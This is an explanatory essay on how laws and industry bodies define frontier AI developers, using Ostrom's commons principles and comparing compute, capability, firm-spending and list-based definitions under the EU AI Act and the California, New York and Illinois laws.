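# Defining who counts as a frontier AI developer and controlling entry

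## What clear boundaries mean and how frontier AI is built

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. Few organisations do this, because training such a model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and scarce expertise. A handful of developers could in principle agree on safety rules and hold one another to them. They would then be a self-governing group, one that makes and enforces its own rules instead of receiving them from a government. The group would need to establish who belongs to it and how to deal with any company or state that later starts building comparable models without having agreed to the rules.

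The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied the same difficulty among fishers, irrigators, foresters and herders. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that people who share a resource of this kind will ruin it, because each gains by taking more even though all lose when everyone does. He called this the tragedy of the commons and argued that only outside force could stop it. Ostrom compared cases in which users had governed themselves, some for centuries, with cases of collapse. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) draws seven "design principles" from the cases that lasted, plus an eighth for larger systems. The first principle is clear boundaries.

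In the analogy to AI, developers are the users and tolerable risk is the resource. Each developer that trains and releases a more capable model uses some of the safety margin that everyone shares.

### The clear-boundaries principle

The principle requires that people know which individuals or households have the right to take from the resource, and where the resource begins and ends.

Ostrom starts from a fisher who leaves young fish in the water, giving up some catch today for a larger one later. If strangers can take the larger catch, the fisher gains nothing by holding back, and at worst the strangers destroy the stock. Where demand is high and many outsiders might come, users place almost no value on future fish, and each does best by taking as much as possible now. So nobody has even a minimal interest in coordinating unless some set of users can keep others out. In a later chapter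 for Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, Ostrom put more weight on trust. With a boundary, people know whom to cooperate with, and those who hold back are reassured that they are not suckers.

The Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon on the Turkish coast illustrates the principle. The government leases it to a fishers' cooperative, and only members may fish there. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) reports that a member must live in one of three adjacent villages for at least six months and have no income from wages. Every member fishes. The members patrol the edge of their waters and chase off or catch intruders, and in 1983 they caught three outside boats. The membership rule is simple enough for neighbours to check, and members have a reason to enforce it because they lose if it fails.

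Ostrom did not claim that boundaries are enough on their own. A closed group can still fish a lagoon empty if its members take as much as they like, so it also needs limits on use.

### How well the evidence supports it

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies relevant to the book's principles and coded 77 cases from them. They split the first principle in two, scoring the boundary around the users separately from the boundary around the resource. For each case with enough information, they recorded whether each boundary was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term.

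| Boundary | Successes with it | Successes without it | Failures with it | Failures without it | Cases that fit the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the users | 31 | 2 | 8 | 22 | 53 of 63 |
| Around the resource | 22 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 29 of 42 |

Cox and colleagues call the support strong for clear user boundaries and moderate for clear resource boundaries. Only two of the 24 communities without a clear user boundary succeeded, compared with 31 of the 39 that had one. Clear limits on who may use the resource look close to a requirement in these cases, though eight communities had them and still failed. The pattern is looser for resource boundaries, since four of the 11 communities without a clear edge to their forest or fishery still managed it well.

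These numbers have several limits. The coders relied on each case author's account of both the boundary and the outcome, and they did not code every case twice. Causation may also run the other way, since a group that has lasted for generations has had time to work out who its members are. All the cases are communities, and a few global companies that compete for the same customers are very different from, say, three fishing villages. Cox and colleagues did not test the principles on larger systems and say they remain unsure whether the principles apply there.

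### Herders and loose boundaries

The first principle drew more criticism than any other in the literature that Cox and colleagues reviewed, though most of the criticism was theoretical. Critics usually complain that the principle is too rigid. Rain in dry grasslands falls in different places each year, and herders survive by moving to wherever the grass is. A fixed line around a pasture, or around the people who may use it, could ruin them. In the African Sahel, neighbouring groups of herders jointly manage overlapping zones and negotiate access to other areas case by case.

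Ostrom answered in the Ingram and Hong volume that critics had confused clear boundaries with rigid ones. Many herding peoples have several boundaries: one around the area where they live, another around their pastures in a normal season, and a third around land they may use in a drought. Outsiders may graze on a group's home territory, but the group has priority there. On this view, the rules are flexible but still make it quite clear whose turn it is to use the land.

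That reply does not cover every case. Moritz (2016), in *Open property regimes*, followed mobile herders in the Far North Region of Cameroon over many years and found open access to grazing without a tragedy of the commons. The herders had rules, but none that kept people out. *Emergent sustainability in open property regimes* extends the argument to eight cases, including fisheries and desert foraging, and identifies eight conditions under which open use can last, such as freedom of movement, low population density, a low market value for the resource and a habit of sharing. When such conditions change, an open regime may become closed or collapse.

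So not every shared resource needs clear boundaries, but the exceptions give AI developers little reason to think they can do without them. Cameroon's pastures stay open partly because nobody can get rich by fencing them, while frontier AI attracts enormous investment from people who hope to do so.

### Using a resource and keeping others out

Two distinctions from this literature matter for AI. The first is between open access and common property, which economists long treated as the same thing. In the standard usage, a resource is open access if nobody has the right to keep anybody out, as in Hardin's story. It is common property if a defined group holds it and can refuse outsiders, as with the Turkish lagoon.

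The second distinction is between the right to use a resource and the right to exclude others from it. Schlager and Ostrom break property into five rights that need not go together: to enter, to harvest, to manage use, to decide who else may enter, and to sell or lease the rights to manage and exclude. They use the term "claimants" for people who can harvest and make rules for harvesting but cannot decide who enters.

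Claimants can do well for a long time. The fishers of Valença in Brazil had only permission to fish their estuary, yet they divided it into zones for different kinds of gear and drew lots for the best spots. This worked for decades because no one else wanted to fish there. Then the government arranged bank loans for nylon nets. The established fishers did not qualify, but wealthy locals did, and they hired inexperienced men to use the nets. The newcomers ignored the old arrangement, fishers were shot, and the fishery was so overharvested that people eventually abandoned it. A voluntary group of AI developers also starts out as a claimant, because its members can decide how they train and release models but have no power over who else does.

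The lobster grounds of Maine suggest how much fishers gain by keeping others out. State licences are easy to get and legally allow fishing anywhere, but in practice the fishers of each harbour decide who may work its waters. *Community Management of the Commons* reports that they first warn an intruder, for instance by tying two half-hitches around the spindle of his buoy, and cut his traps loose if he persists. Researchers compared three well-defended grounds with three adjoining ones whose boundaries had become porous. Schlager and Ostrom report that catches per trap were 60 percent higher in the defended grounds, and that average incomes there were $22,929 a year, compared with $16,449 in the others. The income figures come from only 27 people, so the size of the income gap is uncertain.

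The boundaries had become porous because motors, then a new technology, let men from the inner bays reach the open sea after 1920. The established crews there found that they would lose more by fighting permanently than by sharing.

### Three jobs of a boundary

A boundary can *identify* who is inside, *exclude* others, and *bind* those who enter to the rules. The lagoon cooperative's boundary does all three, but a boundary that does one does not necessarily do the others.

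At Alanya, also in Turkey, the fishers draw up a list each September of everyone eligible to fish, which includes all licensed fishers in the town, whether or not they belong to the local cooperative. They draw lots for starting places and then move one place along each day, so that everyone gets a turn at the best spots. In Ostrom's account, the arrangement does very well at identifying who may fish and binding them to the rules, but somebody else decides who gets a licence.

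Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, had the opposite trouble. A law of 1933 required owners to register their large beach nets and capped the number at those already in use, which was 32. Everyone knew exactly which nets were legal. But officials did not enforce the cap, and by 1945 there were 71 nets, although each extra net was already reducing the total return. Later a local entrepreneur got new nets onto the register through a member of parliament, a rival faction did the same, and the count reached 108. Ostrom stresses that the fishers understood perfectly well what was happening. They had a good register and a rotation that worked, and no authority to keep the next net off the beach. (Ostrom treats a government's willingness to let users make their own rules as a principle of its own.)

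### How developers build a frontier model

Whether a boundary can do any of these jobs for AI depends on what a newcomer needs to build a frontier model. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and oldest stage of training, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text split into small pieces called tokens, each somewhat shorter than an average English word. The network predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the prediction a little better.

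Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, there is a handy estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds that lawmakers have used.

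Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters work on any given token, and an estimate of training compute should count only those. An outsider also needs to know the number of these parameters and the number of training tokens, which many developers don't disclose. The alternative is to estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and what share of their capacity the training used.

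Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. This also uses compute, because the model has to generate every attempt, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, including the many that fail and contribute little to its training. An estimate based on pretraining tokens alone leaves out all of this compute.

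A newcomer can also avoid some of the work of developing a capable model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's ability for a fraction of the original cost, and its training compute total does not include the compute used to train the stronger model. The newcomer does not need access to the stronger model's parameters, only enough of its answers, which a paying customer can often collect.

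A newcomer does not even need the answers from a model with open weights, because the developer publishes the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot recall the copies. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the developer has in practice permanently given up the right to exclude others from that model.

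## Who counts as a frontier developer: four kinds of definition

Most countries don't require companies to hold a licence to train a frontier model, so anyone who wants a list of frontier developers has to start from a definition. The fishers of Alanya, by contrast, could list everyone eligible to fish because each held a licence. Lawmakers and industry bodies have defined frontier developers in four ways, by the training compute behind a model, by how the model compares with the best ones, by the size or spending of the firm, and by a list of names.

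California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, orders the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws, the department has to consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are hard to combine with the law's purpose, because legislators care about what a model can do, and nobody knows that for certain until the developer has trained it. The developer does know beforehand roughly how many chips it will use and for how long.

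### Training compute

The threshold of 10^26 operations in American law comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined mainly by what a model could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. It also had a second definition, based on the amount of computation used in training. This covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this definition as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote detailed technical conditions. The most capable models of the time had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or less, so the 10^26 threshold would cover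 only the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three state laws now contain the same threshold.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that many of its duties begin only in 2028. As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in effect.

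All three laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many kinds of task) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset) or other material modification. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or has begun to. In California and New York, intending to use that much compute is enough, so a company can qualify on the first day of a training run. The definitions of "person" in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* cover companies and other nongovernmental bodies but exclude governments.

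A frontier developer becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In California, every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large one must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its own models internally. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million as a concession to the bill's opponents.

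The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which include models with "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that any model above the threshold has such capabilities. As Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains, a developer can rebut this presumption by demonstrating that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also decide to put a model below the threshold in the category if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The three American states, by contrast, use compute alone to decide whether a model is a frontier model.

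The Act has a second, much lower threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model. The European Commission sets it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The American states' threshold for a frontier model is a thousand times higher, so firms whose models fall between the two have some duties in Europe and none under the state laws.

Compute is the easiest of the four measures to know early. A developer can estimate it before training from the model's planned design or from the chips it has booked. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include both methods. A regulator has to rely on the developer's figures or demand its records.

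Even the developer's own figure depends on what it counts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives several cases that a compute rule has to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved checkpoint, and it is unclear whether the repeated stretch counts twice. If models come to learn continuously after release, training a model will be harder to distinguish from running it. Developers also train models on text that other models have written, and the law may or may not count the compute used to write it. If a model with 200 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text, at 2 operations per parameter per token, that takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4% of the state threshold of 10^26. Writing 50 trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, so whether this compute counts could determine whether the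 law covers a developer near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that states with identical wording might answer these questions differently, and that developers would have a reason to choose whatever method keeps them below the threshold.

They also point out that no machine learning research shows that catastrophic risk begins at 10^26 FLOP. Supporters of the figure mostly agreed, and defended it as a rough way of catching whatever came after the models of 2023 and early 2024. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. These relationships can weaken as training methods change, and officials then need to be able to change the threshold. The Commission can amend its threshold itself. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust who counts as a covered developer, but legislators removed that power, and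 the Department of Technology can only recommend that legislators change the definition.

### Modified and distilled models

When a newcomer builds on somebody else's model, lawmakers have to decide whose compute counts. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes the rule a little more loosely, saying that officials will generally presume a significant change above one-third and otherwise judge case by case whether the model's generality, capabilities or risk have changed enough.

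One-third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. In mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put everything after pretraining at 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute. A company could therefore have taken an open-weight model, redone all of that later work, and stayed well under one-third. The Commission deliberately set the one-third threshold high so that ordinary fine-tuning would not turn thousands of businesses into regulated providers.

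SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed threshold instead of a ratio. It would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, this threshold is close to the European ratio. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it would also cover modifications that are too small to meet the ratio.

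The state laws that passed have no separate rule for modifiers, the companies that modify another firm's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies which only use, host, license or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers in New York. The law is less clear about companies that retrain those models. In California and New York, the compute of a frontier *model* includes the original training run, but a frontier *developer* is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, a modifier has to use more than 10^26 FLOP of its own to qualify. Illinois omits the words about what the person has used, which gives a court somewhat more room to include the original developer's compute in the modifier's total.

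Developers can avoid the compute test more thoroughly through distillation, which New York at first tried to address. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original act covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any smaller model of similar capability that a developer had distilled from one of these, however little its training cost. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments removed both the cost condition and the distillation clause, leaving only the compute test.

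The clause would have been awkward to enforce. A smaller model does not come with a record of which answers its developer trained it on, and many developers have unintentionally trained on text from strong models because it is all over the internet. But the clause did address the problem, which none of the three state laws now does.

### Capability relative to the best models

A definition can also compare models directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison may use standard benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) or tests of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for independent checks on leading developers, covers models that are no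 more than a year behind the best. Article 3(64) of the EU Act allows no gap, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

Suppose one benchmark score could sum up capability, the best widely deployed model scored 100 a year ago, and the best one today scores 120. A new model scores 105. It beats everything that has been out for a year, so the Forum counts it as a frontier model, and under the auditing proposal it is less than a year behind. Read literally, Article 3(64) excludes it because 105 does not match 120, and the category might contain only one or two developers at a time. In practice, as Technology's Legal Edge notes, the Commission has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as matching the most advanced models.

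The Forum's definition and the auditing proposal can classify the same company differently when developers don't release their best models. An unreleased model does not raise the Forum's threshold, because it has not been widely deployed. If the auditing proposal's "best" includes unreleased models, a company could be more than a year behind without any outsider knowing.

Comparing capabilities is attractive mainly because it treats models that perform equally well the same, whether their developers used distillation, a clever training method or a vast number of chips. The bar also rises automatically as the best models improve. *Legal Considerations* describes a 2024 draft of SB 1047 that used a similar test with a fixed reference point, covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained on 10^26 FLOP *in 2024*. That rule would have covered powerful models that were cheap to train,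 but it would have covered more of them every year because the bar was fixed. The final version of the bill dropped this test and required a model to have cost more than $100 million as well as to exceed the compute threshold. This narrowed the bill, since a model had to meet both conditions, whereas meeting either of the draft's two conditions had been enough.

The weakness of a capability test is that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. A relative test also depends on what competitors release in the meantime. A developer might start a training run expecting to lead the field and finish it more than a year behind, or the reverse. The developer therefore cannot know beforehand which rules will apply, though advance certainty was the first thing California wanted from a definition.

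Checking a model's capabilities is difficult too. Anyone who can use a model can run benchmarks on it, whereas outsiders can't check how much compute it used. But good benchmarks are notoriously hard to make, and general-purpose models have different strengths, so a model may lead in programming while trailing in biology. Somebody has to choose the tests and decide how to combine them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law applying only to models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

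Letting the line move causes further problems. Under a 12-month rule, a model that led the field 18 months ago is no longer a frontier model, even though it can still help someone carry out the same attacks. A developer that falls behind also drops out of the group, which would make it harder to maintain a group that depends on its members trusting one another over many years.

### The size or spending of the firm

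Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models, with rules for any developer above a certain size. In their sample wording, this is an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say lawmakers could choose another, or count only spending on compute.

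Their main argument is that many risks do not come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded training method. A company might run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold, and the combination might be more dangerous than one large model. Or it might own one model that is good at acting autonomously and another that contains dangerous biological knowledge, each posing little risk until somebody connects them. A rule that covers the whole company can address all of these risks, including those that a rule covering only models above a threshold might miss.

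Supporters of regulating the company rather than each model compare AI with banking. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and does not change after it leaves the factory. Much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole, because its products change constantly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Frontier developers update their models often, so a law that applies to each new model has to define when an updated model counts as new. A law that applies to the company can require regular reports on whatever it has built. Companies at the frontier also change more slowly than models do, so legislators would have to revise a definition based on companies less often.

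The first of the two most important objections is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries so that each stays below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The state laws count the revenue of affiliates to prevent the same kind of splitting. The second objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms far below the spending line. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary in that case, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. A group that worries about newcomers should take this gap seriously, since most newcomers start small.

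Governor Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after vetoing SB 1047. In its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), the group doubted that generic developer-level thresholds, which use facts that any business has, such as revenue or number of employees, were a good way to define frontier developers. Such thresholds might mislead because a supermarket chain has far more staff and revenue than most AI laboratories, and a small laboratory with rich investors can train a very capable model before it has sold anything.

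This disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold counts only money spent on advanced AI, which excludes the supermarket and includes the well-funded laboratory. The working group's doubts apply more directly to the revenue threshold that California adopted three months later, although SB 53 applies it only to companies that have already met the compute threshold. Revenue there mainly measures which companies can afford the paperwork. The legislature acknowledged that this leaves a gap, finding in the law itself that smaller companies' models may also come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

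Revenue is simple to check once a company has closed its accounts, though private companies need not publish theirs. A revenue test also takes effect late, because a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027, possibly many months after releasing the model that earned the money. A regulator can learn more about a company's AI work from its research spending, and can learn it earlier, because the sample wording includes planned spending. But a company that builds data centres, sells cloud services and trains models has to decide how much of each bill to count as spending on advanced AI, and an outsider can seldom check the division.

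### The draft bill of October 2026

The choice of compute threshold can greatly affect which companies a law covers, as a dispute in Washington showed. In mid-October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X that a safety bill written by the developer Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He opened the post, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), by asking whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St. adds that the draft classes models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. This account of the threshold and the bill's authorship comes from a critic of the bill.

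If the figure is right, Sacks has a point about where the frontier is. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But whether the bill would reach start-ups depends on the rest of the definition. A $500 million revenue condition like California's would exempt most of them from the heavier duties, whatever the compute figure. A presumption that developers can rebut, as in Europe, would let a firm well behind the leaders argue for an exemption, but a compute threshold alone would offer neither protection.

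Sacks objected only to how many companies would have to follow the draft's rules. By contrast, the Center for Data Innovation criticises the higher threshold of 10^26 as well, for missing capable models that take little compute to train. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on capabilities and keep it up to date.

### A list of names

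The simplest definition is a list of names, such as the companies that signed the White House Accord of September 2026. Anyone can check who is on it from the day it appears, without estimating a FLOP count. The list records someone's earlier judgement about who mattered rather than measuring anything. A list is the best definition for a group that wants its members to know exactly whom they are dealing with. The drawback is that a newcomer stays off the list until someone notices and adds it, or it asks to join.

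New York and Illinois combine a list with a definition. Both states will prohibit a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there unless it has filed a current disclosure statement giving its names, addresses and main owners. Illinois requires a new statement every year and New York every two years. The filings will amount to a register of developers, much like the register of nets at Mawelle, except that the law will ban unregistered developers from operating. The states still depend on developers to come forward, and the requirement does not apply to a developer with less than $500 million in revenue, however capable its model.

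*Legal Considerations* explains that American chemicals law uses a list in the opposite way. The Environmental Protection Agency lists the substances that firms make or have made in the country. Anything not on the list counts as new, and a manufacturer needs permission before making it, so the rule covers new substances automatically. For AI, a regulator could list the models it already understands and treat the rest as unfamiliar. But developers publish too many small models for the regulator to examine them all, so it would still need a threshold to decide which unfamiliar ones to examine.

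### Five invented developers

The definitions agree on obvious cases. A company that earns billions from AI and leads the benchmarks with a model trained at 10^27 FLOP is a frontier developer under any of them. The hypothetical developers below show where the definitions differ.

- The leader has the best model in the world and trained it at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It earns $3 billion a year and spends $4 billion on AI research.
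- The start-up is a year old and has no revenue. It has spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money on AI research and trained a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is eight months behind the best.
- The distiller trained a model on the leader's answers, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It is six months behind and spends $80 million a year.
- The modifier took an open-weight model that another company had trained at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and added 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The result is four months behind the best. Its budget is also small.
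- The retailer earns $40 billion a year, mostly from shops. It spends $1.5 billion on AI research and has trained an inefficient model at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is two years behind.

| Developer | EU Act: presumed systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | State laws: frontier developer above 10^26 FLOP | No more than a year behind the best | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | On a list drawn up last year |
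|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up | Yes, could try to rebut | Yes, lighter duties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distiller | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Modifier | No, not treated as the provider | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| Retailer | Yes, could rebut | Yes, full duties | No | Yes | No |

The state laws do worst here. They don't cover the leader, and their heaviest duties apply only to the retailer, whose model is the weakest of the five. The leader would count as a frontier developer if it had also trained another model above 10^26 FLOP, because one such model is enough. Even then, the duties for frontier models would not apply to its best model.

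In the modifier's case, the two stages of training add up to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the finished model is over the state threshold. But the original company used only 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the modifier only 2 × 10^25. On the natural reading of the California and New York laws, the finished model is a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer. The European rule doesn't cover the modifier either, because it requires the modification to use more than a third of the original compute, and this one used 22 percent. The original company is still responsible in Europe for its own model, but not for the modifier's changes.

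New York's old distillation clause would not have covered the distiller either, because it applied only to models distilled from a model above 10^26 FLOP, and the leader's model does not exceed that threshold. In Europe, the Commission could designate the distiller's model by decision, though because the model is six months behind, it might not qualify as equivalent to the most advanced models.

Only the capability test catches both the distiller and the modifier, and only after they finish training. A lawmaker could cover all five developers by including any that meet either the European compute threshold or the one-year capability test, but that would mean regulating a retailer whose model is two years out of date. If developers instead had to meet 10^26 FLOP, have a model within a year of the best and spend $1 billion on research, the law would cover only the start-up, which gets the lighter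 duties in all three states because it has not sold anything yet.

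## Why a fixed compute threshold stops matching the frontier

Developers have put more compute into their largest training runs every year since the 10^26-operation threshold first appeared in American rules in October 2023, so more models cross it, including some well behind the best. Developers have also learned to get more capability out of each operation, so some of the best models stay below the threshold.

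### Too many models above the threshold

The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of notable AI models, such as those that set a record, cost a great deal to train or attract many users. It estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first of these to take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

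Epoch projected the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on chips, the computing speed that a dollar buys and the length of the run. In its median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run of early 2030 would use about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest run of early 2025. Since 2010, a few models each year have used nearly as much compute as the largest run, while many have used far less, and Epoch assumed that this distribution would roughly continue. It then projected the total number of notable models, which has grown by 18 percent a year, randomly sampled that many from the distribution and counted those above 10^26 FLOP. By early 2030, 10^26 FLOP would be an average amount of compute for a notable model.

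The results depend a good deal on investment and how many developers share in it. If spending on the largest cluster of chips levels off at $30 billion and only one or two developers keep up, Epoch projects about 10 models above the threshold by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and many developers stay near the front, it projects about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. With a lower threshold, the count rises sooner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

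These figures count models, and the number of developers would be much smaller, because a company with five large models adds five to the total. But Epoch counts each new training run only once. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 by further training its earlier model, V3, so Epoch counts the two as one. A law that treated every such variant as new would cover more models.

Whether 200 models are too many depends on the threshold's purpose. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will probably be far more capable than Grok-3 because training methods will have improved, so a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger might want to cover all 200. The Center for Data Innovation objects that many developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk would have to write risk frameworks and pay for audits. A self-governing group also has reason to want a short list, because its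 members have to monitor one another.

Epoch's projection for the start of 2027 comes due in a few weeks, but outsiders will find it hard to check because most developers keep their training compute secret. When Epoch AI looks for models above 10^25 FLOP from lesser-known developers, it searches for benchmark scores that at least match those of the weakest models known to exceed that threshold. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it can overestimate the compute used to train an efficient model. The best evidence from 2026 comes from a single developer, Anthropic, and suggests that outside estimates have been too high. If other developers have become equally efficient, the true count may be closer to Epoch's low scenario of 10 than to its median of 30.

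### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that a developer that put no limit on the speed of its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, because experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning would all require a great deal of it.

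Four days earlier, David Sacks had argued against a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27. That figure may be right for some of them, but it is at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figures include reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so omitting that work doesn't explain the low totals. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of models from prices and hardware, points out that the statement, with its qualifier "most", is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that they did. Nesov had earlier put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP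 but now thinks the true figure was probably lower, which shows that even a careful outsider's estimate can be far off.

Such exceptions matter under California's SB 53, because a single model above 10^26 FLOP makes a company a frontier developer. Some duties then apply to a large developer as a whole, such as giving employees an anonymous way to report dangers and not punishing those who do. But the developer has to cover only the models above the threshold in its risk framework, release reports, summaries of risk from internal use and notices of critical safety incidents.

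If Fable exceeded the threshold and a new Opus model did not, Anthropic would have to publish a report for Fable but not for Opus, even if Opus were among the best models in the world.

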